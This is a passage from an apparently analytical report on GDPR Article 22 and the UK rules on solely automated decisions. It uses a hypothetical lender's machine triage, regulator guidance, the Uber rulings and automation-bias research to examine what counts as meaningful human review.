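According to the study, human involvement can itself be a safeguard, but it "must be applied to every candidate, not just those who score ...". The rest of the chapter still allows a system to reject candidates. Employers may either involve a person meaningfully in each decision or take solely automated decisions and apply the legal safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. They may not review only the high scorers and then treat the whole process as exempt.

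Human involvement must also be consistent within a hiring stage, so a thoughtful interview panel at the final stage does not count as involvement in the software's decision to remove a candidate at the first. The regulator's exception for fixed rules covers "kill questions" (yes-or-no questions about matters such as the right to work in the UK), so software can filter candidates on their answers without human involvement.

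### Why a spot check does not count as involvement

Reading a random sample of files does not count as meaningful human involvement under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making. The guidance says ad hoc spot-checking "isn't sufficient because some automated decisions won't receive a check". Reviewers should meet the draft's criteria for a proper review every time they make a decision about a person.

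The regulator's reason applies even if the lender's 5% sample is carefully planned rather than ad hoc, because any sample leaves some cases out. If the lender checked 95% of its 8,500 automatic decisions in advance, the other 425 applicants would still have had no human involvement. A court could disagree with the draft, but the regulator's reason follows closely from the words of Article 22A.

Spot checks are still useful as audits, which some statutes require. An audit may lead the lender to correct its model, which helps next month's applicants but not this month's.

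### Evidence from EU courts and regulators

The EU evidence on this question is more scattered, and much of it comes from disputes about other issues. In a commentary on SCHUFA, De Cooman lists four controversies over Article 22, including what counts as a decision in multi-stage profiling and what "solely automated" means.

The Court of Justice has come closest to a per-person rule in cases about security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, which concerned automated analysis of phone and internet records for links to terrorism, the Court required "individual re-examination by non-automated means" of any positive result before the authorities act against the person (Palmiotto 2024, *When Is a Decision Automated?*). In a later case about airline passenger records, it said that member states must also give their authorities the staff and materials to do these reviews.

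A government could not satisfy that rule by showing that officials had re-examined most of the people flagged. But the rule does not require anyone to review people the system did not flag, and it rests on fundamental rights rather than Article 22. It supports the per-person reading for decisions that harm someone, such as the lender's 2,500 refusals, but has little bearing on the 6,000 approvals.

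Palmiotto treats automatic approvals in two migration schemes as solely automated decisions under Article 22, even though caseworkers handle other applications in the same schemes. The rules of ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who need no visa, provide for automatic authorisation when the system finds no match against its databases and risk indicators. National officials process the other applications by hand. Norway's immigration directorate automated positive decisions on some family residence and citizenship applications and left the rest to caseworkers. Palmiotto in effect applies the per-person reading without naming it, but this is a scholar's interpretation rather than a court ruling.

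The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber after finding that, between 2018 and 2022, the company's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". If nobody was involved at any point, the two readings give the same result, so the case does not test between them.

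Uber disputes the finding on permanent deactivations, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026). It says that people reviewed all of them and that suspensions for suspected fraud were generally brief. If that is right, Uber could argue under the process reading that its procedure was never solely automated, because it included human review before permanent removal. Under the per-person reading, that review would not help a driver whom the software suspended for a week and then reinstated, because no person considered his suspension before it took effect.

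The Dutch authority's public comments fit the per-person reading better. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". A comment to the press is weak legal authority, though, and the courts may see the facts differently. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judicial decision as of 8 October 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary on the website of the EDPB, the joint board of EU data protection regulators.

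Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide, gives organisations more room than the ICO's study does. It holds that the stage at which a person reviews the machine's result is irrelevant, and it treats the ranking of job applicants as mere support, provided that the selection is not itself the final decision. The lender would still fall short, because the guide requires a person who can review the result on its merits and who "actually exercises that power". No officer does so for the 2,500 automatic refusals, where the sorting is the final decision.

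SCHUFA gives the process reading some support, because the Court of Justice relied on the banks' general practice and did not ask whether a bank employee had opened OQ's own file. But the Court used that practice to extend protection to an individual. It does not readily follow that an organisation's careful treatment of some applicants can remove protection from others.

For platform workers, legislation now answers the question. Kaamel explains that Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Article 22 has exceptions, so even if it applies person by person, it would not have required a human decision every time. It would therefore be a weak argument for a company to say that legislators would not have needed the new rule if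 Article 22 already applied that way.

### The case for judging the process as a whole

Supporters of the process reading can point out that human attention is limited, and that spreading it over every case may make decisions worse. Reviewing 1,500 files at £200 each costs the lender £300,000, and reviewing all 10,000 would cost £2 million. On the same £300,000 budget, the lender could spend only £30 on each of the 10,000 files. If £200 pays for an hour of an officer's time, £30 pays for nine minutes. An officer with nine minutes is more likely to follow the score, and applicants in the uncertain band, whose cases most need careful thought, would lose most of the attention they now receive.

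The machine is also more consistent. A fixed model gives identical files identical scores, whereas two officers may disagree about the same application, and one officer may judge it differently on different days. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, lists faster decisions, more consistent application of rules and better fraud detection among the potential benefits of automated decisions. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the earlier calculation of the lender's thresholds overstated their accuracy by assuming that they made none. If the system wrongly refuses fewer people than the officers would, requiring officers to review every refusal could increase the number of wrong refusals.

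These are good reasons to allow some automated decisions, but they do not show that a person took part in them. A law can classify the 8,500 decisions as solely automated and still permit them under conditions, as UK law generally does. Under the per-person reading, the lender would then have to pay to meet those conditions, but not to have someone review every file. If 2% of the 8,500 applicants asked for a human review afterwards, the lender would pay £34,000 for 170 reviews, plus the expense of informing people and handling their requests. This is far less than the £1.7 million needed to review all 8,500 in advance. The per-person reading would cost the lender more in the EU, where the decisions must also fall within one of Article 22's exceptions.

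Consistency is valuable only if the model is right. A model that scores people with short credit histories too low will do so consistently. Officers may not discover the problem even if they review the uncertain band carefully, because the model may have scored many of those people below 0.40, and officers don't review cases in that range.

The process reading also needs a minimum share of cases that people must review, and Article 22 does not set one. If reviewing 15% of files takes the whole process outside the rules, it is hard to say why reviewing 5% or 1% would not. An employer could review only the applications of people it expected to hire and claim exemption for every rejection. The per-person reading needs no minimum share, only a record of which cases a person considered and how.

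Figures about oversight can hide this difference. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. A lender that checked one automatic refusal in twenty could truthfully count itself among the 84%, so the survey is little help in estimating how many people receive decisions that nobody checked.

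The per-person reading also has awkward results. An applicant with a score of 0.39 gets the protection of the rules on automated decisions, while one with 0.41 does not, and neither knows about the threshold. The lender cannot tell applicants in advance which group they will be in. It can avoid most of the difficulty by offering all 10,000 the same safeguards, though some of the notices will be unnecessary. That drawback is tolerable and smaller than the gap the process reading leaves. The per-person reading is the better interpretation of the UK statute and probably of Article 22, although there is less EU evidence.

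### What both readings miss

Neither reading protects someone whose case a person reviewed after a machine had already biased the process against them. Palmiotto argues that the legal categories fail to capture most systems of this kind because they are designed for machines that replace the official. Her article draws on Derya Ozkul's research into European migration and asylum administration, where people remained involved in some form in most of the processes. The software took over part of the work, and the legal test of whether a decision was solely automated left that part largely unexamined.

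She proposes to ask what the system automates and for what purpose, and distinguishes three uses:

- *Automated triage* assigns cases to staff. In the UK's settlement scheme for EU citizens, which had received more than 7.2 million applications by March 2023, software sent the more complex cases to more senior caseworkers.
- *Automated suspicion* marks people for investigation. A Home Office tool sorted couples who planned to marry into red and green groups to detect sham marriages. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews, home visits and a delay of up to 70 days.
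- *Automated evidence* helps to prove a fact. German asylum officials use software that estimates which dialect a person speaks and adds the percentages to the case file.

The UK's visa-streaming tool illustrates her point best. From 2015 to 2020 the Home Office used it to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers examined high-risk applications more closely. When campaigners challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

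With that tool, applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused, but people in the high-risk group also received the most human attention. If officers had approved low-risk applications without really reviewing them, the per-person reading would have brought the successful applicants within Article 22 and left out many of the people the tool harmed.

Palmiotto would fill this gap with fundamental rights and the law of each field. A person flagged as a suspect could ask whether the suspicion was individual and reasonable, and someone facing automated evidence could demand to see it and respond to it. These safeguards remain useful even when an official has read the whole file.

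Her claim that automated case management falls outside Article 22 is less secure. It holds for a system that only chooses which caseworker will read an application. But the ICO's hospital example suggests that Article 22 can cover systems that set the order of cases, since delay can harm an applicant before any caseworker opens the file. She also accepts that officials who receive an automated warning may have discretion only "formally". If they follow the warning almost every time, SCHUFA suggests that the warning may itself be the decision.

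## What makes a person's involvement "meaningful"

An official who opens every file but follows the machine's warning almost every time may not be deciding anything. The same may be true of the loan officers who handle the 1,500 applications in the lender's uncertain band. If an officer only glances at the score and clicks "refuse", the applicant is in the same legal position as the 2,500 whom the system refused on its own.

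The UK statute does not fully define "meaningful human involvement", but it requires anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The ICO explains that reviewers often find profiling too complex to explain or challenge. Organisations depend mainly on regulators for the rest of the definition.

### Five official tests

EU data protection authorities addressed this question early, in guidelines (WP251) that they revised in February 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying automatically generated profiles without influencing the result does not count as meaningful involvement.

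The ICO's draft guidance sets out similar ideas as five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while doing so can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer also needs training in the system's logic, limits and risks, and must take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The most practical text is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. It contains dozens of questions for organisations about their reviewers, screens and workloads. The authority issued the final version in July 2025. According to its press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the final version covers the same four factors as the draft: people, technology and design, process, and governance.

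The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) expressly offers no legal interpretation but is a good guide to why reviewers fail. Of the five texts, only California's 2025 regulations on automated decision technology are binding. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027.

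| Text | Authority | Competence | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WP251 | Can change the decision | Competent to change it | All the relevant data | Organisation records the stage of review |
| ICO draft | Discretion to alter the decision | Understands the system's logic, limits and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision applies |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft | Free to overrule in practice, without punishment | Knows the subject and broadly how the algorithm works | More than the algorithm used, where relevant | Before the final decision |
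| EDPS | Can override without fear | Expert in the field; trained on past failures | Enough to evaluate the output | Before the output takes effect |
| California | Can make or change the decision | Can interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | While making the decision |

A junior clerk who must follow the score fails all five tests, and so does a senior clerk who doesn't know what the score means. The texts differ more on how much the reviewer must know about the person being scored and about the AI system.

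The Dutch draft goes furthest on information about the person. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a warehouse worker whom an algorithm marks as underperforming because he clocked in late, when he had been at a dentist appointment. A reviewer who may look only at the data the algorithm used cannot learn about the appointment, and the authority considers that such a decision may still count as solely automated. The ICO's criterion refers to the data on which the decision was based. A narrow reading would let an officer check only the model's inputs, though the ICO calls its list non-exhaustive.

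California has the most lenient rule on what a reviewer must know about the system, requiring only that they know how to interpret and use its output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes the strictest position in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch government about software that selects tax returns for manual checks. The authority says the official must know how the selection rule works and how it shapes the final decision. Otherwise, the decision counts as solely automated even though a person handled the file.

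That requirement is hard to meet when even a model's developers cannot fully explain how it works. A sensible minimum is for the lender's officers to know which factors put a particular file in the uncertain band, so they can check whether those factors mean what the model assumes. The Dutch authority's later draft also lets organisations divide the work, so a doctor who cannot master both the medicine and the algorithm can decide with a colleague who understands the software.

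Formal power to overrule an AI system does not make reviewers' involvement meaningful if they feel unable to use it. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Spanish data protection authority's test covers pressure on the reviewer as well as authority, training, means and time.

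Reviewers also need to know when to disagree with the system. Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* draws this lesson from cases about a Portuguese university's exam-monitoring software, Dutch gun-licence applicants and Austrian job seekers. Even where a person had the power to make the final decision, it could count as solely automated if they had no clear instructions or training on when to follow the system.

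No regulator sets a minimum review time. The Dutch authority says only that the right amount of time depends on the context, and that daily targets can leave reviewers too little. The lender's officers have about an hour for each of their 1,500 files. If managers doubled the number of files without hiring anyone, the officers would keep the same legal powers but have only about half an hour per file.

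### Why choosing the thresholds does not count

The ICO does not treat the managers' choice of the lender's thresholds as human involvement. This can seem odd, because the managers affect far more outcomes than any loan officer, who changes one result at a time.

In the ICO's view, designers act too early to change a specific outcome. The lender's managers knew that some applicants would score 0.37, but not that one would be a nurse whose missed payments were a bank's mistake, and nobody opened her file to find out. Having an employee enter her details doesn't count as meaningful involvement either if the system then makes the decision.

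The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its view, a person must step in after the decision is made and before it takes effect, not between the application and the decision. A threshold that managers chose in January would not meet this requirement, because they set it before the application was made.

If an organisation's only human choice is its routing policy, every case that the system closes is therefore solely automated. Bias tests and quarterly reviews of the thresholds are good practice, but they do not change this, and neither does giving a supervisor the power to halt the whole system. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends this "stop-the-line" authority. It is useful because a supervisor who notices a surge of refusals can protect later applicants, but she still has not considered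 the cases already refused.

Like the employers in the ICO's recruitment study, the organisation can either add a real review before its decisions apply or meet the legal conditions for solely automated decisions.

### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some drivers had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. They asked for the explanation that the GDPR guarantees people subject to solely automated decisions, so the court had to decide whether Uber's staff had played a real part in the decisions to remove them.

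Uber argued that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. The district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown how the employees assessed the drivers' cases or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The Court of Appeal concluded that the employees' involvement was little more than symbolic.

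The Ola case concerned outputs that drivers might never see, including fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles. The court treated these too as solely automated decisions. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains why the effects in the two companies' cases were significant. Some decisions repeatedly changed how much work a driver received, and therefore his income. Others amounted to serious accusations that could lead to a report to the regulator or the loss of a taxi licence.

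The authority also reads the Ola ruling to mean that the test is whether a kind of decision *could* significantly affect people, not whether it did in the particular case. That reading would settle, at least in the Netherlands, one of the questions Binns and Veale left open about potential and realised effects.

The main lesson of the Uber ruling for the lender is that it needs proof of what its loan officer did. Uber had two people approve each closure, where the lender has only one officer, and it still lost because it could not show what they had done. The ICO advises organisations to keep a record of how a person was involved. A useful record would include which documents the officer opened, what she considered besides the score, and why she agreed or disagreed with it. A log with only her name and the time of her click would leave the lender with roughly the same lack of proof as Uber.

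### Whether reviewers correct the machine

The legal tests assume that a trained person with time and authority will notice when the machine is wrong. Experiments, mainly on *automation bias* (the tendency to trust automated output too readily), give only limited support for this assumption.

EDPS cites a 2023 experiment from the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were wrong, and these lowered the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists, who rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

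An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, is closer to the lender's situation. The researchers recruited 1,400 professionals and studied decisions in lending and human resources. They showed some participants recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So a loan officer may have every power that the ICO lists and still leave a discriminatory score unchanged because she is focused on avoiding bad loans.

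Explanations of the machine's reasoning can make human review worse. In a 2021 experiment, also cited by EDPS, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. A lender that shows its officers a simple list of reasons for each score may be helping them to meet the legal tests while making them less likely to spot errors in the scores.

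A wider review also casts doubt on the idea that adding a person improves decisions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks. Combining people and AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

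The official texts differ on what counts as meaningful oversight. The EDPS defines it as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, so a careful officer who overrules a good model and is usually wrong has not provided it. She would still meet the ICO's criteria, which require the reviewer to be able to influence the outcome but don't require her to improve it. The ICO's approach is the more workable legal test, since a lender cannot know on the day of a decision whether its officer or its model was right. But a lender's compliance with it is not evidence that its decisions are accurate.

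### Reviewers who see only the cases a machine selects

In most of these experiments, reviewers saw a machine's assessment of each case. In machine triage, the system also selects which cases reviewers see, and this can affect their judgment even if they don't see a score.

Computer scientists call one version of this arrangement *learning to defer*. A model handles the cases it is predicted to get right and passes the rest to a person. In the simplest form, it passes on any case in which its confidence falls below a threshold, much as the lender's system does with its uncertain band. Researchers usually assume that people are equally accurate whatever mix of cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption.

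The researchers first tested three methods for deferring cases to people. In a collection of chest X-rays, the rarer diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images. The researchers set the methods to defer roughly 10% of all cases, and the methods deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with that diagnosis. In three other collections, making one category scarcer in the training data increased its share of the deferred cases. In one collection of tweets, that share rose from about half to about 90%.

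The researchers then recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who had not repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images that a model had deferred as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group received equal numbers of both, a second received 90% smooth galaxies, and a third received 90% non-smooth. The images came from the same two pools in every group, and nobody saw the model's opinion or learned whether their own answers were correct.

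People did worse on whichever type of galaxy they saw most. Participants who saw an even mixture classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw mostly smooth ones. The second group classified 86% of its few non-smooth galaxies correctly, but its overall accuracy was 65%, against 75% for the group with the even mixture, because most of its images were of the type it found harder.

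This differs from the pattern found in research on airport screening, where staff who rarely see a weapon tend to miss it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mixture and distrusted long runs of the same answer, like students who have ticked "B" five times in a row. In the two uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. Pesenti and colleagues do not regard this exploratory part of the analysis as conclusive.

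Classifying galaxies is very different from assessing loans, and the participants had no professional training. But if fraud investigators reacted in the same way, they would wrongly suspect more innocent people. Suppose that software flags 1,000 customers, 900 of them innocent. An investigator who closes one innocent case after another may begin to feel that a guilty one is due. If this reduced her accuracy on innocent customers by ten percentage points, as it did for the participants with smooth galaxies, she would wrongly suspect another 90 people.

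Some evidence also favours letting a model select the cases people review. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on cases a model had deferred than on a random selection. Machine triage also spares officers thousands of easy files that could dull their attention.

None of the five official texts prevents an organisation from using reviewers who see only machine-selected cases. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expressly accepts this arrangement for public bodies, provided the selection has no significant effect before an official reviews the case. The official must check whether the assumption behind the selection holds for the person under review. For example, if a tax office selects first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes, the official must find out whether this homeowner made one.

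The lender's officers can therefore meet the tests, but the arrangement may make them less competent over time. An officer who joined after the lender installed its system may know exactly how the score works but not what a typical borrower looks like, because she may never have read an ordinary strong application. She would then have little to compare the doubtful applications with.

### Hiding the score and adding ordinary cases

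The simplest remedy is to let reviewers decide before they see the AI system's output. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends this as a way to test whether reviewers have enough room for their own judgment, and the EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way. Because this approach takes time, it suits loan decisions better than emergency decisions.

When a machine selects the cases that people review, hiding its score conceals only part of its assessment. The cautious lender's officers, for example, still know that every file they receive failed the automatic test. An investigator who receives a file marked "potential fraud" has already seen the most influential part of the assessment. A neutral label would help a little, as would removing the red warning colours that the Dutch authority criticises, but the reviewer would still know why she had been sent the file.

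The Dutch draft therefore also suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust the selection. The lender could pick 150 of its 8,500 automatic decisions at random and add them, unmarked, to the officers' 1,500 files before any letters go out. About 106 would be approvals and 44 refusals. At £200 a file, this would add £30,000, or a tenth, to the present cost of reviews. If the earlier error rate holds, about nine of the 44 refused applicants would have repaid. When officers approve any of these applicants, the lender eventually learns whether they repay.

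Adding ordinary cases is harder to justify when the review burdens the person being reviewed. A loan applicant chosen at random loses nothing if an officer reads her file, but a taxpayer chosen at random might have to produce three years of receipts. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens nevertheless recommends random sampling where AI selects people for fraud investigations, because it helps reveal discrimination. An organisation that investigates only the people its system flags will find fraud only among them, and may take this as proof that the system works. The least intrusive approach is to begin with documents the organisation already holds.

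Pesenti and colleagues propose an easier measure, telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. If reviewers make mistakes because they expect a balanced mix, correcting that expectation might be enough. The researchers did not test this, and an officer warned that most of her files are bad risks may start refusing good ones.

Planted cases test attention more directly. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments, then tell the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS checklist extends the idea to other automated decisions, as long as the exercise harms neither the operators' performance nor any real person. It recommends recording how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also suggests workload limits for each shift, regular tests of how operators decide without the system, and a second independent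 reviewer for decisions with serious effects. A second reviewer is most useful if she does not know what the first one concluded.

The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, so an organisation that satisfies every item may still lose in court. The results could also be used against it. If the lender plants 20 applications with obvious errors and its officers notice four, it has learned something useful about its reviews, but it has also created good evidence for any refused applicant who claims the reviews are a token gesture.

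## When the law allows decisions with no human review

A lender makes solely automated decisions if its officers rubber-stamp refusals or don't review them at all. These decisions can be lawful under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has three exceptions, or gateways: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. On the per-person reading, the lender needs a gateway for each of its 8,500 unreviewed cases.

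*Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) notes that scholars have compared the article to Swiss cheese because of these gaps. The gaps are narrower for machine triage than they appear.

### Necessity for a contract

Lenders and employers will usually try the contract gateway first, because they sort people to choose whom to contract with. A tax office cannot use this gateway because it has no contract with taxpayers.

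In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court of Justice interpreted the word "necessary" in Article 6 of the GDPR, which covers the use of personal data generally. It held that the use must be "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. If the same test applies under Article 22, saving money will not be enough to make a decision without human review "necessary".

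The data protection authorities' WP251 guidelines are also strict, but they accept that automated decisions may be necessary to produce a shortlist when an employer has very many applicants. In their example, an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and cannot practicably find the suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications. The example implies that rejecting an applicant can be necessary for entering into a contract, even though that applicant gets no contract, because it is part of finding the person to hire.

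The lender has a weakness that this employer may not have. Its officers already read 1,500 files, so a refused applicant can argue that they could have read hers too. An officer would have read it if her score had been 0.41 instead of 0.39. On this view, sending some cases to staff shows that human review was possible for all of them.

This objection is too strong, because a lender that can pay for 1,500 reviews may be unable to pay for 10,000. It would also, perversely, apply to a lender that kept some loan officers for difficult cases but not to one that employed none.

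A narrower version, in which people review only the 2,500 refusals, is harder to answer. It would cost another £500,000, and the cautious lender, which automates only approvals, already works this way. This suggests that a workable, less intrusive alternative exists, at least for firms that can afford it. A lender whose thresholds depend on the cost of reviews has an even weaker case. If that cost rises, an applicant can lose human review although nothing about her or the loan has changed, so the lender can hardly claim that automation has become indispensable to the contract.

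An organisation can therefore rely on the contract gateway most safely when it receives too many applications for people to read them all. Its case is weakest for refusals that it has the resources to check. Automatic approvals are easier to defend because applicants often want a fast answer.

An organisation that the law allows to make decisions without human review must still provide safeguards. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food-delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over algorithms that managed its riders. Lazcoz and de Hert report that one of the violations was relying on contractual necessity without taking the protective measures that Article 22 requires.

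### Authorisation by law

Public bodies depend mainly on the second gateway, which requires EU or national law to authorise the decision and lay down suitable measures to protect people's rights. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible use. A law that only gives an agency the task of paying benefits or a bank the right to lend is not normally enough, because it doesn't authorise decisions without human involvement. Even laws about scoring can be inadequate, as the Wiesbaden court suspected of the German provision at issue in SCHUFA.

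Legislators can limit the authorisation to certain outcomes. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers decide claims automatically when they grant the customer's request. An automatic refusal is lawful under this section only where the insurer applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the customer can then demand human intervention. The rule for granted requests resembles the cautious lender's arrangement. A similar law on credit would cover the lender's 6,000 approvals, but its 2,500 refusals would need another legal justification.

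People may have less protection when the law authorises a decision than when the organisation relies on a contract or consent. For contract and consent, Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view and a right to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures", and Lazcoz and de Hert point out that the GDPR doesn't specify what these are. Member states have interpreted the phrase differently. Recital 71 calls for human intervention "in any case", but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves. A benefit claimant may therefore need to read the national statute to learn whether she can insist on a human reviewer.

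### Explicit consent

The lender could ask for consent by adding a box to its application form, but under the GDPR people must give consent freely and can withdraw it at any time. An applicant who must tick the box to get a loan has little real choice. The problem is worse for job applicants and people dealing with public authorities, because they have even less bargaining power.

With triage, the lender doesn't know which applicants' cases will go unreviewed until the system has scored them, so it must ask all 10,000 for consent beforehand and offer a human decision to anyone who declines. If 2,000 decline, officers must read all of their files and 15% of the remaining 8,000. That makes 3,200 reviews instead of 1,500, and the extra 1,700 would cost £340,000.

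Some lenders can afford to offer a human decision to everyone who wants one, and this gives applicants a better choice than most consent forms do. It also makes it harder to fall back on the contract gateway, because a lender that makes this offer will struggle to argue that automation is necessary. Consent is nearly useless for fraud detection, because the people most worth investigating would refuse it.

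### The stricter rule for special category data

Article 22 prohibits solely automated decisions based on special category data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership, even if one of the three gateways applies. The two exceptions are when the person has given explicit consent to the use of those data, and when the use is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of EU or national law. In both cases the organisation must also have suitable safeguards.

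A lender can collect such data without asking for them. An applicant's bank statements may show payments to a fertility clinic, a church or a trade union. In a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. For example, the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A model that learns from every line of a bank statement may therefore base a refusal on special category data even if its developers didn't intend it.

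The lender could remove such transactions before scoring. It could also send the affected files to officers, because the stricter rule in Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the decision. This would be a sensible use of machine triage, provided the officers really decide each case. The lender would still need a legal basis under Article 9 of the GDPR to handle the data.

### What the UK changed

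UK law no longer requires a special legal ground, such as necessity for a contract, for most solely automated decisions. A loan applicant in Dublin can argue that the lender did not need to automate its decision to refuse her, but an applicant in Leeds cannot use that argument. The UK lender still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the applicant's data, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs hers.

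The UK kept the old structure for special category data. Article 22B of the UK GDPR allows decisions based on this data with no human review in only two situations, one of which still requires the decision to be necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

| Data behind an automatic refusal | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Income and repayment history only | One of the three gateways, plus safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
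| Some health data, used with explicit consent | Allowed with safeguards if a gateway also covers the decision | Allowed with safeguards if the consent covers all the personal data behind the decision |
| Some health data, used without consent | A gateway, a substantial public interest based on law, and safeguards | Contractual necessity or legal authority, plus a substantial public interest and safeguards |

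The consent condition is stricter than its EU counterpart in one respect. A British insurer that has consent to use a customer's medical records does not meet the condition if it also relies on her claims history without her consent.

Another limit in Article 22B affects fraud detection. The 2025 Act created a list of *recognised legitimate interests*, including the detection of crime, which organisations can rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. An organisation that relies on one of these interests for any of the data processing behind a significant decision may not fully automate that decision. A bank that wants software to freeze accounts without human involvement must therefore find another lawful basis, which will usually require it to weigh the interests.

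Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful and which effects count as significant, and they can add safeguards. The boundary between the 1,500 reviewed files and the 8,500 unreviewed ones could therefore move without a new Act.

### How a refused applicant can obtain a human review

When an organisation makes decisions this way, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also part of its draft guidance, explains what each safeguard involves.

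The information must concern the particular decision, so a general privacy notice is not enough. For a loan, the ICO suggests that an applicant might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. When the lender announces the decision, it must also explain how to challenge it. By making representations, the applicant can supply information the system lacked, such as a bank's letter admitting that it recorded a missed payment by mistake.

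The safeguard of human intervention lets applicants bring their own cases to a human reviewer. Machine triage sends an officer only the files that score between two thresholds, but an applicant who asks for human intervention gets a review whatever her score. The 2,500 people whom the system refused can therefore obtain a review that triage did not give them. EU consumer-credit law gives borrowers a further right of this kind.

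The ICO's criteria for the reviewer largely match those for meaningful involvement before a decision. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the applicant.

Spot checks don't satisfy the human-intervention safeguard. The ICO reasons that the organisation starts a spot check, whereas a person exercises the right to human intervention after learning of the decision. By that reasoning, a lender that audited every refusal a week later would still have to review a file again when the applicant asked and had something to add.

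The two kinds of review find different mistakes. Assume, as before, that about 500 of the 2,500 refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose that 10% of those 500 ask for a review, along with 5% of the other 2,000, who have less reason to feel wronged. Officers then receive 150 requests, 50 of them from people the system refused by mistake. A random check of 150 refusals would find about 30. Requests find errors more efficiently than random checks if applicants have some idea of whether the system misjudged them. But the other 450 wrongly refused applicants do not ask for a review, and many of them may have lacked the time, confidence or English to do so.

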